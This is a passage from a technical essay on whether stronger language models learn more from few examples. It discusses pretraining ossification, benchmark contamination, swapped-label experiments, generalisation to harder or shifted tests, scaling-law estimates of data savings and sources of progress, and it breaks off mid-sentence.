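| 1,280 | 0.444 | 0.448 | 0.436 | 0.410 | 0.390 |

The second-smallest model did best at every resolution, but most of the margins are small, and at the lowest resolution the largest model slightly outscored the smallest. The study's headline figure, a 22-fold advantage for the smallest model, comes from dividing the detection score by the model's file size, so it mostly measures file size. The accuracy results support the weaker conclusion that extra parameters brought no benefit with this much data.

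The larger models might have overtaken the smaller ones with more images. Using all the images instead of half raised the score of the 25.4-million-parameter model by 0.025 and that of the smallest by only 0.007. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi also cite work by Brigato and Iocchi in which smaller image classifiers beat larger ones only below 160 images per class on two datasets and 80 on a third.

Language models may avoid the crossover because pretraining has already ruled out most of the wrong ways to fit a few examples. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi make a similar argument in reverse. They claim that pretraining on everyday photographs was useless for their solar panel detectors, and take as proof that the detectors scored almost zero before fine-tuning. But a detector that has never been given a label for solar panels will score close to zero even if it has learned useful features, such as edges and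 textures. A better test would train the same detectors from random weights for comparison. They also used the same learning rate for all five detector sizes, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can even hurt performance when there is enough task data. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with large Python datasets, their smallest models (about a million parameters) did better when trained from scratch than when first pretrained on ordinary text. The pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needed to come within 1% of its best loss. In terms of the data multiplier, pretraining now had the same effect as removing some of the Python data rather than adding more.

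They call this *ossification*, because the weights seem to get stuck in a state that suits the old data. They did not try to fix it. They took their training settings from models trained on text from scratch, and different settings might have helped. They also left open whether large models would behave the same way.

Too much pretraining can hurt larger models as well. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

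Springer and colleagues argue that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to small models' weights, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and at some point the damage outgrows the benefit of further pretraining, so performance after fine-tuning declines. Smaller updates limit the damage but also limit how much the model can learn. The researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

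Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how a model's size affects when earlier training starts to slow new learning. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. More training on the other languages usually helped at first but later slowed learning. The slowdown began after the first rotation for the 5-million-parameter model and after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter model.

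The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so a model ten times larger can train on a little under seven times as many tokens before it declines. If the trend holds for larger models, the decline would come after 1.8 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion at 7 billion. Both figures are compatible with what Springer and colleagues saw, but they are long extrapolations, as the largest model in the fit had 314 million parameters. The measured effects were also small, mostly a percent or two. Still, Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so the decline could affect models already in use.

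The three smallest models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this way also declined when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause.

Pretraining loss can therefore be a misleading measure of strength. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied *weight decay*, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Some models trained with stronger decay were worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. This may also help explain why Lin and colleagues could not predict the best fine-tuned model from performance before fine-tuning.

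### Telling these cases from ordinary narrowing

More labels narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker model when they contain information the weaker model lacks and that model has the capacity to learn it. A few thousand labels for one narrow task rarely come close to exhausting a modern language model's capacity, which is probably why capacity limits show up mainly in pretraining.

The loss on the training examples helps to show which condition has failed. A model that can't fit its training examples has a problem with capacity or optimisation, and more labels are unlikely to fix either. If it fits them but doesn't improve on new cases as the training set grows, the examples may lack the necessary information. Adding that information to the input, as Kirstain and colleagues did with answer options and passages, should start to close the gap.

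When the stronger model does worse with few examples, the first thing to try is several more runs with more training steps and a learning rate chosen for that model. If it then does better than the weaker model, the training method caused the reversal. If it still does worse but improves faster than the weaker model as examples are added, a larger training set may reverse the order.

With very large training sets, the comparison should include a model of the same size trained from scratch. Otherwise, harm from pretraining looks the same as a capacity limit, because both make the model stop improving too early. A larger model would fix a capacity limit, but harm from pretraining may call for less pretraining or none.

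## Is the low-data advantage better generalisation or prior knowledge?

A stronger model that leads with 20 examples may have learned more from them, or it may have had less to learn. At least four explanations fit the same early lead:

- The stronger model saw the test in pretraining, or something very close to it.
- It already knew the task, and the examples only showed it which task to do.
- It has better *features*, which are internal representations of things like tone or topic. Fewer examples are then enough to fix the rule that connects the features to the labels.
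- It is better at inferring new rules.

All four can be true of the same model, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Scores with no examples | Learning curve | Invented tasks | Tests unlike the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the test | Stronger model already ahead | Lead changes little | No lead | Lead disappears on new questions |
| Knew the task | Ahead if the instructions name the task | Jumps with the first few examples, then flattens, even if their labels are wrong | No lead | Lead lasts wherever the known task still applies |
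| Better features | May be level | Steeper at first, then the weaker model catches up | Lead only if the rule uses familiar features | Lead lasts if the features still fit |
| Infers rules better | Level | Lead grows until the stronger model has found the rule | Lead | Lead lasts if the same rule applies |

### Models that have seen the test

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for contamination from popular tabular datasets, such as the Titanic passenger list that students use to practise predicting who survived. They showed the models several consecutive rows of a file and asked for the next one. Both models reproduced rows of the Titanic file exactly, which is only possible from memory.

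Bordt and colleagues then put 20 labelled rows in the prompt and measured accuracy on other rows, with each dataset in four formats. The first was the published file. The second changed a few digits without affecting the answer. The third also reworded the column names and values without changing their meaning. The fourth removed the meaning by renaming the columns X1, X2 and so on, and putting all the numbers on a standard scale.

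Changing the digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic data from 96% to 82%, and GPT-3.5's from 81% to 78%, so GPT-4's lead fell from 15 points to 4. Averaging the published accuracies in the same way over more datasets gives the following leads for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, in percentage points.

| Format | Five memorised datasets | Four newer datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Digits changed | 2.8 | 5.0 |
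| Reworded | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Names and units removed | 0.0 | −2.0 |

On the memorised datasets, about half of the lead disappeared with a few changed digits, though most of that drop came from the Titanic. On the newer datasets, neither the digits nor the wording mattered, so memory of the file can't explain the lead. Removing the names and units did eliminate it. GPT-4 seems to have been ahead because it knew more about things like credit records and commuting, and with 20 rows of anonymous numbers it was no better than GPT-3.5. (A fifth new dataset, about a fictional spaceship, did not show the same drop when the names went. Its column names were fictional too, so general knowledge was little help to begin with.)

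A model can also seem good at forecasting because it has memorised the data. Given 20 days of the NASDAQ share index, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value with an average error of 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022, which was after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given a smaller error for 2022, 1.20%. GPT-3.5's errors for the two years were 0.65% and 1.35%, so GPT-4 was much more accurate only for 2020, the year that the models' training data could have covered.

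*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) used dates in the same way for 12 language models and 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairings, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56, afterwards. Models beat the *majority baseline*, which always gives the most common label, far more often on the older datasets. Where contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples. The newer datasets were not harder for fine-tuned models, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

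The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 scored higher on average than its predecessor, text-davinci-001, on datasets from before 2021, but lower on later ones. Tests on only the older datasets would have made the newer model look like a better few-shot learner.

These models are weak by current standards, and beating the majority baseline is a coarse measure. Li and Flanigan also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of examples a model reproduced exactly from a database-query task and its accuracy on that task. This is limited evidence of memorisation, because a model that writes correct queries will match some of the originals by skill.

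Removing copied questions from the training data can leave behind differently worded items that teach the solution to a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for such items. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

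They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so a small improvement might not have been visible. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the rate in real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

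A model's score can therefore reflect practice on a benchmark even when a particular question is new to it. Models with more training data have had more chances to get such practice, and outsiders can seldom check whether they did. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) audited six models, including DeepSeek-R1, and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can hide the evidence of earlier contamination, so a test that finds none in a reasoning model proves little.

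### When the labels in the prompt are wrong

If examples only tell a model which task to do, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving models 16 examples in the prompt and replacing the correct labels with random ones. They used 26 datasets and six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, and in most cases it stayed well above the score with no examples.

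Other parts of the examples mattered more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Going beyond eight examples brought little improvement, whether the labels were correct or random. The second explanation predicts this, because more examples add little information once the model has recognised the task.

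Most of those results came from models with up to 13 billion parameters, and larger models behave differently. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. The first kind had correct labels and the second had random labels. The third wrote the correct labels as arbitrary numbers or symbols and gave no instructions, so a model had to work out from the examples what "0" and "1" stood for.

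With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters did better than guessing, but accuracy hardly improved with size or more examples. Pan and colleagues call this ability *task recognition*. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones gained a lot. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues call this second ability *task learning*, and conclude that it is the only one of the two that grows with scale. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that the two abilities compete during pretraining. They also combined two small models, which together outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

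The term "task learning" may overstate what the model learns. In a film-review task with the labels 0 and 1, the model has to detect that the examples differ in tone and infer which digit means "positive". A model that already represents tone well could do both from a handful of reviews without learning anything new about reviews. So the results show that recognising the task from the label words isn't the whole explanation, but they are consistent with both better features and better rule inference. The larger models' curves were also flatter when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder to represent than tone.

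Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples that contradicted what they already knew. They swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should then score well below the 50% expected from guessing. With 32 swapped examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels in more than three quarters of its answers. Small models stayed near or above 50%.

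The result is surprising because larger models presumably associate "positive" more strongly with its usual meaning. It is also hard to attribute to size alone. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters never fell clearly below 50%, so Wei and colleagues count it among the small models. Google's PaLM models give cleaner evidence because they differ only in size, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. PaLM models further trained to follow instructions did no worse than guessing, so that training had made them less likely to follow the swapped labels.

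When the labels were "foo" and "bar", larger models gained more from each extra example than smaller ones. On RTE, PaLM with 540 billion parameters did well, while the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion scored close to chance.

### Swapped labels on newer models

Most of the recent replications use small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports that they overrode the usual meaning of a label in exactly 0% of cases. That figure is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both.

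With eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% on film reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were swapped, so it followed the swapped labels about half the time. With one swapped example, accuracy had dropped by only 5 to 10 points. Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped, and Wei and colleagues had used four times as many examples. With more examples, an 8-billion-parameter model might have learned to follow the swapped labels consistently.

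Other results suggest that it could have. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned swapped labels for financial news, but it needed far more examples than it took to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including models with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels on some tasks. The ability that Wei and colleagues described as appearing at large scale may therefore partly depend on how many examples each model needs. None of these studies measures that number for a strong and a weak model from the same family.

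The random-label result has held up in newer small models, except when every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to tell dogs from cats. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs. Eight examples with one label are decent evidence that the answer is always the same, though Liu treats the result as a failure. Changing one label to "dog" raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%.

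### Rules that no model has seen

Tasks with swapped labels still rely on a familiar distinction, so tasks with invented rules are a better test of inference. The invented arithmetic in *MatheMagic* is the clearest case, because nearly all the models started with similar scores and GPT-5 then scored far higher than the others as examples were added. Having already seen the test or known the task could not produce that pattern, though fluency with ordinary arithmetic may have helped GPT-5 test candidate rules.

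Bordt and colleagues used a task with even less to recognise. Each example was a row of random numbers, labelled according to a hidden weighted sum of those numbers. With eight numbers per row, GPT-4 improved steadily as examples were added, while GPT-3.5 barely improved. The gap therefore widened with more data, as the fourth explanation predicts. But with 200 examples, GPT-4 did only as well as copying the label of the most similar row, and worse than *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that fits exactly this kind of weighted sum.

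Two more recent studies gave models the rule in words instead of examples. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave 11 frontier models the formal rules of a programming language in which familiar operators had new meanings. Accuracy was much lower than with the ordinary rules, and only a few models did well. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages with unusual features to GPT-4o and several open models, and found that the models often followed the rules. Both studies test how well a model applies a new rule, but learning from examples also requires inferring the rule. A model that correctly inferred a new meaning for "+" but reverted to the usual one when answering would still have a poor learning curve.

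### Tests unlike the training examples

A model that learned the intended rule should keep its advantage when the test cases change. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 datasets covering three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. They fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data and compared those with equal accuracy on ordinary test cases, because a model that does better on ordinary cases usually does better on unfamiliar ones too. They counted a model as more robust if it did better than its equals on cases from a different source.

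Larger BERT models needed fewer examples on all three tasks, but they were more robust on average only for sentiment. More pretraining also reduced the number of examples needed on every task, and it improved average robustness for sentiment and sentence pairs but not for finding answers. Larger models were less robust in one case. After training on single sentences from film reviews, they improved on similar sentences but not on full-length reviews.

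Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on inputs phrased as natural-language prompts. The prompts improved sample efficiency and average robustness when examples were scarce, but both advantages had disappeared by about 1,000 examples for sentence pairs and 130 for sentiment.

So models that needed fewer examples did not reliably learn rules that transfer better. When both models get the same 100 examples, the larger one may still do better on unfamiliar cases, but often by no more than one would expect from its higher accuracy on ordinary cases.

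Averages over several tests can hide a large difference on one kind of case. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned models on the full MNLI training set and tested them on part of HANS, a dataset built to detect models that rely only on shared words. That shortcut gives the right answer for half of the sentence pairs and the wrong one for the other half. The table shows accuracy (%).

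| Model | Passes through the data | Ordinary test | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |

After one pass through the training data, RoBERTa-large led the other model by 2 points on the ordinary test and by 72 points on examples where the shortcut fails. After six passes through the same data, the 72-point lead had shrunk to 16. Much of the early difference therefore came from how quickly each model stopped relying on the shortcut.

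Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the last column from the one before it. This score can be misleading because it doesn't reflect overall accuracy. After six passes, BERT-base's score of 18.5 is nearly as low as BERT-large's 14.6, but averaged over both halves, BERT-base is right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, while BERT-large is right 75% of the time. On a similar test of paraphrases, size made much less difference, and the two RoBERTa models were nearly equal after six passes.

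Fewer than one in a thousand of the MNLI training examples contradict the shortcut, so models have few counterexamples to learn from even in this huge dataset. Bandel and colleagues think larger models learn better from such rare cases because of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 33% lower than RoBERTa-base's on unlikely sentences but only 8% lower on likely ones. This supports the idea that pretraining gives larger models better features, though it doesn't prove that the models use the same ability in both tests.

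### From easy questions to hard ones

Another way to change the test is to make it harder than the examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with answers and tested them on hard ones, such as college science after high-school science. They used up to 10 examples in the prompt or 160 for training. Their measure is the share of the gap recovered:

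(score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

All three scores are for the hard test. A share of 100% means easy examples helped as much as hard ones. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. On the high-school and college questions, it was close to 100% for the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With even easier examples, it dropped to 74% for 8th-grade questions (ages 13 to 14) and 57% for 3rd-grade questions (ages 8 to 9).

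The measure compares each model only with itself, so stronger models may still be better at generalising from easy cases to hard ones despite this result. Suppose a small model scores 40% with no examples and 44% after either easy or hard examples, while a large one scores 60% and 68%. Both recover 100% of the gap, although the large model gained twice as much and extended its lead.

A few high-school questions can't contain college chemistry, so the models must have known it already. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that the examples bring out existing knowledge rather than teach entirely new skills. They also tried trivial questions in the right format. The results still depended on how hard the example questions were, so the examples do more than show the answer format. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, in which case some of the apparent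 generalisation would be memory.

### Is prior knowledge just another name for generalisation?

One can object that better generalisation and prior knowledge are not alternatives, because no learner can generalise without assumptions. Suppose someone sorts messages into "yes" and "no" using three yes-or-no features, which give eight kinds of message, and has labels for five of them. There are eight ways to label the other three kinds, and all of them fit the data. Each of those three kinds is a "yes" in four of the labellings and a "no" in the other four, so the learner can only choose by assuming that some rules are more likely than others. On this view, a good prior is what makes generalisation from few examples possible, and calling it "only prior knowledge" makes no sense. The Bayesian bound on a learner's extra loss supports this, since the bound is lower when the true rule has a higher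 prior probability.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the four explanations equivalent, because some kinds of prior knowledge apply to many more tasks than others. A memorised answer helps with one question, a good representation of tone helps with every task that depends on tone, and a tendency to try simple rules first helps even with rules that nobody has thought of yet. Logistic regression beat GPT-4 on the hidden weighted sums because its built-in assumption was exactly right for them, but that doesn't make it the better learner in general.

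Pretraining can produce broad assumptions as well as narrow ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small networks to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt. When the training functions varied little, the networks could infer only functions similar to those. Once the variety passed a certain level, they switched to a solution that worked for every linear function. Both abilities came from pretraining, so showing that an advantage came from pretraining doesn't show that it is narrow.

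Prior knowledge alone doesn't determine how well a model generalises. Lampinen and colleagues gave the same model the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model could reverse the facts, inferring "B is A" from "A is B", when they were in its prompt but not when it had been fine-tuned on them.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to concepts from pretraining. The same might be true of GPT-5 and the invented arithmetic, since pretraining surely included puzzles in which symbols swap meanings. No test score can completely rule this out. But if a model can "recognise" almost any rule that people invent for it, the distinction between learning and recognition no longer matters to anyone using it.

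I would therefore call an early lead better generalisation to the extent that it carries over to tasks the model could not have been trained on. By that standard, GPT-4's lead on the Titanic data was mostly not generalisation, and its lead on the newer tables was useful knowledge of the world. GPT-5's lead on invented arithmetic was probably better generalisation.

### Where the two views lead to different decisions

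A user doesn't need to know why the stronger model is ahead on a common task with ordinary labels, but the reason matters more when an organisation's labels follow its own conventions. If the lead comes from knowing what "offensive" usually means, it should shrink or even reverse where the annotators meant something else, as they did in many of the cases where untrained Jev fell short. If the lead comes from inferring rules, the stronger model should start badly and then overtake the weaker one as examples are added. In the second case, a user who relied on a zero-shot trial would pick the wrong model, so the user needs to measure at least a short learning curve on their own labels.

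The views also differ on how much careful labelling matters. A model can recognise a task from only a few examples, even if their labels are sloppy. In Pan and colleagues' results, however, random labels did more harm as model size and the number of examples increased. Someone who moves to a stronger model may therefore have more reason to check the labels, because the new model relies more on them.

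Hase and colleagues found that if hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, easy examples more often gave the better score on hard questions for the same budget. Easy examples should work when the model already has the knowledge and the examples only need to bring it out, but not when the hard cases follow rules of their own, such as the exceptions in a new tax code, which no number of simple tax returns would reveal.

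### An experiment that could separate them

The models should come from one family with the same pretraining data and differ only in size. Ideally that data would be public, so that researchers could search it for duplicates. Each comparison would use four versions of a task:

1. a familiar task with ordinary labels
2. the same task with arbitrary symbols as labels
3. an invented rule about familiar features, such as "accept the review if it is negative and mentions a place"
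4. an invented rule about strings of meaningless symbols

A program would generate the invented rules after the models' training ended, and the researchers would keep the rules private. If the stronger model leads only on the first version, it had seen the test or knew the task from its labels. If it also leads on the second and third but not the fourth, that suggests it has better features. A lead on the fourth is the best evidence of better inference.

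The models should also have equal accuracy before they see any examples. With arbitrary labels assigned at random, every model starts at chance. On the familiar task, researchers would have to pick datasets on which both models score the same without examples. They should choose the datasets using one set of cases and measure the curves on another, or they will pick datasets on which one model scored well by luck. Models with equal scores can still differ in prior knowledge. Two models can both score 50% on reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" when only one of them can recognise sarcasm, which is why the version with meaningless symbols is necessary.

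Differences in how much models have practised the test format need a separate correction. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes *train-before-test*, which trains every model on a task before comparing them, so that earlier exposure matters less. A study of learning curves would have to do this training on other tasks in the same format. Otherwise, the models would do the learning that the study is meant to measure before measurement starts.

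The curves should run from zero to several thousand examples, both with fine-tuning and in the prompt (up to as many as fit), and include a control with random labels. Testing many different rules is more useful than asking many questions about one rule. If the stronger model's lead has a standard deviation of 15 points across rules, its average across 100 rules has a standard error of 1.5 points.

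At each point on the curve, researchers would also test the models on two shifted datasets where the same rule holds. One could use longer inputs, and the other could use cases where an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers should compare the models at the same number of examples, to show which one a user should choose, and at the same accuracy on the ordinary test, to show whether the stronger one learned a rule that transfers better.

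If the stronger model needed fewer examples only for rules about familiar features, the two sides could still disagree about whether to call that generalisation, but they would make the same prediction about the next task.

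## Have newer frontier models become more sample-efficient?

GPT-5 learned far more from eight examples of invented arithmetic than GPT-4o-mini did. This may be because its training method gets more out of each training example, or because it was trained on more and better data. Its test scores are compatible with either explanation.

People in this debate also use "sample efficiency" to mean two different things. One is *pretraining efficiency*, which is how much text an untrained model needs to reach a given loss. The other is how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn a new task, which most of the comparisons so far have measured. One can improve without the other. For example, training the same architecture in the same way on ten times as much text doesn't change pretraining efficiency, but the resulting model may need far fewer labels for a new task.

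### How much text can a larger model save?

The claim that larger models are more sample-efficient goes back to Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of different sizes, not different generations, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones reached any given loss after processing fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later objected that Kaplan's team had measured loss partway through long runs, before the learning rate had come down, and that a run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted adds a term that falls with model size to one that falls with the amount of data, so a larger model can still reach the same loss with less data.

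In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses that law to argue that size alone can't make models learn as efficiently as people. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He writes that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal model needs by only a factor of about ten.

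With the best split of a computing budget, as before, the size term A/N^α is β/α times as large as the data term B/D^β. Infinitely many parameters would remove the size term. The loss then stays the same if the data term grows by a factor of 1 + β/α, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants A, B and E drop out. The exponents published by Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, give a factor of about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the published values fitted the original results poorly and re-estimated them. The new exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of 7.

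The table shows how many times less data a larger model would need to reach the same loss. In the last column, the starting model has trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter for its computing budget.

| Increase in parameters | Optimal start, original exponents | Optimal start, new exponents | Overtrained start, original exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.7 | 7 |
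| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 | 43 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.2 | 110 |
| No limit | 8.5 | 7.0 | 200 |

The last column is probably closer to current practice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times because smaller models are cheaper to run. These models have few parameters for the amount of text they are trained on, so adding parameters would greatly reduce the text they need. Patel's factor of ten may therefore be much too low for them. But most of the extra saving comes from reversing a deliberate choice to use data in place of parameters. A factor of 200 is also far below the factor of 50,000 or more that separates a person from a frontier model, so his conclusion about people still holds.

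Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, but that depends on the exponent for size. If it were 0.1, with the same exponent for data, the factor for a compute-optimal model would be about 120.

The calculation can't show whether training methods have improved, because it holds them fixed. Researchers can find methods that need less data when they look for them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimates that stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), larger models, repeated passes over the text and averaging over several models could together match its baseline with about a fifth of the text, given enough computation. Developers who had plenty of text and too few chips had little reason to use more computation to save text.

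### Old recipes on new data

Patel argues more broadly that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, since it uses computation to find solutions for the model to imitate. Part of his evidence is how quickly open models catch up. Since January 2026 they have lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Patel reasons that rivals can copy data by training on a public model's answers, but can't copy secret training tricks that way.

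This is indirect evidence, because rivals can also hire people who know the tricks or rediscover them. Some tricks do seem to help a lot. Magic, which has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic credits better algorithms. But a model trained with less computation doesn't necessarily need less data.

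Patel and Han tested the claim directly for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe (the architecture, optimisation algorithm, learning-rate schedule and so on) and a public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected as useful from a crawl of the whole web. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair when the training data differed so much.

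At 10^19 arithmetic operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave the same gain as multiplying computation by 12.0. Replacing the recipe gave the same gain as multiplying computation by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Improvements in recipes and in datasets hardly interacted. An additive statistical model with a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. Better text therefore helped the old recipes about as much as the new ones, which suggests that the text had improved more than models' ability to learn from it. If the 3.7-fold saving in computation from better recipes falls equally on model size and tokens, a 2025 recipe needs about half as many tokens as a 2019 one, which is a modest gain for six years of research.

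I am more cautious about the factor of 12. Dataset builders now choose text partly by whether it raises scores on benchmarks like these, so some of the gain may come from text that resembles the test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common near-duplicates of test questions are in Olmo 3's training data.

The other problem is scale, since training GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main value of newer recipes was to make very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models can't measure that.

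Some recipes also save more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described in Epoch AI's review of software progress, compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes. One is the switch to the transformer, which came before Patel and Han's starting point, since GPT-2 was already a transformer. The other is the ratio of training text to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) suggests mixture-of-experts models as a further example, using invented numbers for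 illustration. The true factor for recipes at the frontier could be well above 3.7, but nobody has published an experiment that measures it.

Estimates from real models are higher and much less certain. The Epoch AI review puts software progress, which includes algorithms and data, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three earlier estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Their experiment leaves out private methods, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the frontier's scale, so one would expect a lower figure.

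The review largely agrees with Patel about what drives the progress. A gain of 10 times a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. The review attributes much of the gain to better data, including text written by other models, and much of the rest to a few algorithms that help at large scale.

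All these figures are for computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a way to get at data. It starts from the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets newer models make better use of each token and each parameter. In outline, the law becomes

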